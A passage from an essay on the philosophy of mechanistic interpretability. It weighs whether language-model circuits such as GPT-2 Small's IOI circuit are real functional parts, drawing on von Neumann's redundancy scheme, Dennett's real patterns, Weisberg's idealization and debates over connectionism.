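Decomposition itself is in doubt when two different procedures fit a network equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed an intervention test in their tiny XOR networks. Studying a larger part of the network would not settle which steps the network takes.

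### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The fourth premise assumes that a circuit can't have a more definite role than its components do. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, given as lectures in 1952 and published in 1956, describes a machine for which this is false.

His method starts with a logic network R, designed as though its parts never failed. He replaces every wire in R with a bundle of N wires, and every part with about 3N parts that together operate on whole bundles. A bundle carries a "yes" if more than 93% of its wires are active and a "no" if fewer than 7% are, and anything in between is a malfunction.

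Errors would build up from step to step, so the machine also needs what von Neumann calls restoring organs. A simple one takes the wires in randomly mixed groups of three and outputs whatever the majority of each group carries. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is active, the fraction of active outputs is the chance that at least two wires in a group of three are active:

α* = 3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 3α² − 2α³

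A bundle that starts with 80% of its wires active has 90% active after one pass, 97% after a second and 99.7% after a third. A bundle that starts below 50% falls towards zero in the same way.

This reliability requires a lot of redundancy. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

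A circuit researcher who studied such a machine without knowing how it was made would find that cutting any one wire changes nothing, and that many different sets of wires are enough to carry a message. If the restoring organs make no errors, 5,500 active wires out of 10,000 are enough, because seven passes through the organs raise the active share above 93%. Two such sets can share as few as 1,000 wires, an overlap of 10% by the measure used for circuits. But the machine still computes what R computes, and each part of R has one definite job.

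Redundancy shows that functions do not map one-to-one to places in the model. A modular description may still be correct at a higher level, where each unit is a whole bundle or a whole group of heads.

This shows only that such a description is possible. Von Neumann began with R, but nobody designed a language model from a simpler network that we could recover. The wires in a bundle are also interchangeable and don't respond when their neighbours are cut, whereas backup heads have their own weights and contribute more when the name movers are missing. Backup heads are closer to what Warren McCulloch, who co-invented the idealised neurons of this period, called a "redundancy of potential command". In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, he applied the phrase to a region of the brainstem in which control passes from point to point.

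von Neumann himself doubted that brains work like his machine. He thought that the scheme followed a fixed plan too slavishly, and that nerves seemed to carry quantities by the density of their pulses and not just yes or no. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it needed better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

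### Why standing opposition is harder to explain away

Counterweights, the later components that oppose an earlier one in proportion to its signal, don't repair damage the way a restoring organ does. Suppose damage reduces a signal from 1 to 0.8. A restoring organ raises 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves 1 alone, so it repairs half the damage. A counterweight that cancels half of whatever it receives turns 1 into 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.4. The absolute loss is smaller, which would count as self-repair in an ablation study, but the damaged signal is still a fifth weaker than the intact one.

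If we repeat the restoring step, every signal ends up near 0 or 1, except one that starts at exactly one half, whereas repeating the counterweight brings every signal near 0. Von Neumann pointed out that pushing all signals to a single level destroys information. So with counterweights, there are no discrete levels at which we can leave the interaction between the components out of the description.

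One could still group the opposing components together and describe their net effect. But head 10.7 opposes any prediction that repeats a token from the context, so it would have to belong to the groups for many behaviours. In the five model families where neighbouring layers oppose each other, the groups might include most of the model.

A better reply is that components can oppose each other in a predictable way. In an amplifier with negative feedback, a circuit subtracts part of the output from the input. Engineers know how each part affects the next, so they can calculate the result. Similarly, if a component's contribution follows the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues fitted, its dependence on the earlier signal is just a number that we can include in the description.

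This gives up the claim that components work independently but keeps the idea that they are distinct parts. It is practical only if few of the numbers matter. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and a description with thousands of important slopes would not simplify much. Whether opposition rules out a modular description therefore depends on Simon's question of how many strong couplings there are.

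### Realism about explanations inside networks

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call this explanation the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of what the model does on some range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at every layer.

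This test is much stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which only compares outputs. A subgraph that passes the usual test by giving the right answer with 96% of the model's edges set to zero could still fail this one if its activations are quite different from the intact model's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument is an old one from the philosophy of science. It would be a miracle for a theory to make successful new predictions if it were nowhere near true. They first apply this to networks, arguing that because networks predict new data so well, their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and holds up when researchers intervene, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

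Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't support this. An explanation's success is a reason to think it is roughly right, but a different explanation might be just as successful, as with the two XOR algorithms. Only the complete record of every calculation the network performs is clearly unique. They accept that this record is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and on how much precision the purpose requires. If so, a single computation may have several equally good short descriptions.

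Self-repair is not a serious problem for this view. An ur-explanation covers the model's behaviour on a range of inputs, so it could include the backup heads and the conditions under which they matter. Existing circuits are a bigger problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that passing the statistical tests of Shi and colleagues would give some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to believe that a circuit matches the ur-explanation, but the IOI circuit passed none of the tests. Someone can therefore be a realist about explanations inside networks and still doubt that the best-known circuit is one of them.

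### No single true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for the "One True Decomposition". In biology, a mechanism usually contains smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple event to someone studying a brain region and a complicated one to someone studying ion channels, and neither description is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research.

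They apply this to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into features. Depending on the settings, one autoencoder may find a single feature where another finds several narrower ones. Researchers often treat this variation as a defect because they assume there is a correct number of features. If no correct number exists, the variation is less of a problem.

Some disagreements about circuits could also be between compatible results at different levels of detail. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a set of edges looked nearly complete when they ran whole components and badly incomplete when they ran single edges.

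Pluralism about levels doesn't settle disputes within a level, though. The two XOR algorithms give different accounts of the same steps in the same network. The two IOI subgraphs are both sets of edges, so neither is a finer description of the other. The standard that Williams and colleagues propose is more demanding here than it may sound. A decomposition that counted the subgraphs as two working mechanisms might be useful for other purposes, but it would be a poor guide to intervention if it wrongly predicted the effect of deleting one.

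### Circuits as idealizations

Scientists often use models they know are false in some respects, such as frictionless planes. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguishes three reasons for doing so. *Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem to make it manageable, in the hope of removing the simplification later. *Minimalist* idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference. *Multiple-models* idealization uses several conflicting models, each useful for some purpose.

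The IOI circuit works reasonably well as a Galilean idealization. It leaves out a lot, but researchers can add some of it back, as Zhang and colleagues did with the heads behind many of the model's errors.

The circuit is less convincing as a minimalist model, because how much the name movers matter depends on whether the experiment lets other heads respond. Researchers might end up with one circuit for predicting the model's ordinary mistakes and another for predicting the effects of ablation, which would be a case of multiple models.

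An idealization can still describe something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every point, even if that description gets some points wrong. He allowed that people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define structure as compressibility, so the realist and the defender of idealization are close on this point.

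Dennett's criterion gives a rough way to compare circuits. Choosing 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads takes about 95 bits. Choosing 1,158 of its roughly 32,500 edges, as in one of the IOI subgraphs, takes about 7,200 bits. Since each sentence offers a choice between two names, 7,200 bits would be enough to list the right answers to 7,200 sentences. A subgraph that only picks the right name is therefore a compact description only if it does so on far more than 7,200 sentences. The list of heads would need to work on far fewer, although a full account would need more bits to describe what each head does.

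The 26-head circuit also yielded a new prediction that repeating both names would make the model err much more often. The circuit is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, at least on the templated sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but a noisy one, since it misses most of the model's own mistakes.

### Scepticism about the programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that language models are complex systems, with countless weak and nonlinear connections, and that such systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt we would need such a large model if a paragraph could capture its behaviour.

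Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that removing entire layers from a model often changes its behaviour little. They infer that individual components offer far less insight than the organisation between them. But this robustness is weak evidence against the existence of real parts, because the machine in von Neumann's lectures keeps working after losing many of its wires and can still be described exactly in terms of its parts.

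The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model briefly, but weaker against circuits, because a circuit explains one behaviour on a limited set of prompts. A short explanation of how a model closes a quotation mark doesn't imply that the rest of the model is unnecessary.

The critics' best objection is that short explanations leave out the edge cases, which are often where the risks are. The evidence on faithfulness supports this. The IOI circuit does well on average but fails badly on particular sentences.

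They also judge the field by its record and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which found components that performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. But knowing the mechanism has sometimes helped. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes an image model, CLIP, that classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to both pictures and written words, which made the error easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

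Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. The disagreement is partly about the size of the parts. Kästner and Crook count as a component any structure that serves a specific function, including a representation spread over many neurons. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge of reductionism, because a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to treat the lowest level as the most important.

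Simon wrote that if there are important complex systems that are not hierarchies of parts, we may largely fail to observe or understand them. This should worry both sides, because researchers may have found circuits mainly where models happen to be modular. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model may process the other three quarters differently.

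### Functional parts and classical constituents

An older debate about neural networks concerned a stronger kind of part. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thoughts have constituents, as sentences have words. In a "classical" system, a representation of "John loves Mary" contains a representation of John, and the system's operations depend on that structure. This would explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that neural networks either lack such constituents or merely provide the hardware for a classical system.

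Circuit analysis doesn't presuppose constituents of this kind, which are parts of a representation. A circuit requires only functional parts, such as the attention heads and neurons that operate on representations.

Some circuits may work in a fairly classical way. The name movers in GPT-2 Small copy whichever name they attend to, and their behavior depends more on a name's position than on its identity. This resembles a rule that applies to whatever fills a certain slot. But Wang and colleagues discovered this by experiment, and their method would have worked just as well if the heads had treated each name differently.

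For circuits to be combinable, they would have to be more like the classical constituents Fodor and Pylyshyn described. A classical constituent contributes the same thing wherever it appears, so one can predict the meaning of a new combination. Researchers could predict what two circuits will do together only if circuits were similarly consistent, and there is little evidence that they are.

The argument against circuits most closely resembles an earlier one about beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain neural network models of memory are correct, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind.

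According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs and desires to be *functionally discrete*. For example, a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and we can ask which belief or desire was at work on a particular occasion. In the networks they discuss, each connection helps to store many propositions at once, so there may be no fact about which stored proposition produced an answer. Corbi, in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, replies that common sense isn't committed to beliefs being discrete.

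Ramsey and colleagues illustrate what it means for two states to be distinct with an example that looks a lot like a backup head. Alice wants to talk to her research assistant and also wants to send some e-mail, and she can do both at her office. It may be that only the first desire made her go. Without it, the desire to send e-mail might have taken over and she would have gone anyway. Having a backup is therefore no reason to deny that a part is discrete, since we have to tell two parts apart before we can say that one took over from the other.

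A person can lose a belief about their keys without losing anything else, and it is the same belief each time they use it. By the same standard, removing a circuit should leave the model's other abilities intact, and the model should use the same circuit each time it does the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of attention heads and MLPs mostly failed the first condition, and circuits made of neurons failed the second.

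Circuits could exist even if they differ from what researchers first supposed. Ramsey and colleagues compare two ways a theory can fail. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus and Galileo didn't show that his planets were unreal. By contrast, when chemists gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, they concluded that it didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart, but think the distinction depends on how different the old and new entities are.

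The name movers seem to be real parts of the model. Wang and colleagues' first tests were misleading about how much the model needed these heads, but the heads exist and copy names, and later work has refined the account of what they do. The circuit that Drori found for answering "when" after a woman's name seems much less likely to be real, because the model it was found in doesn't do this.
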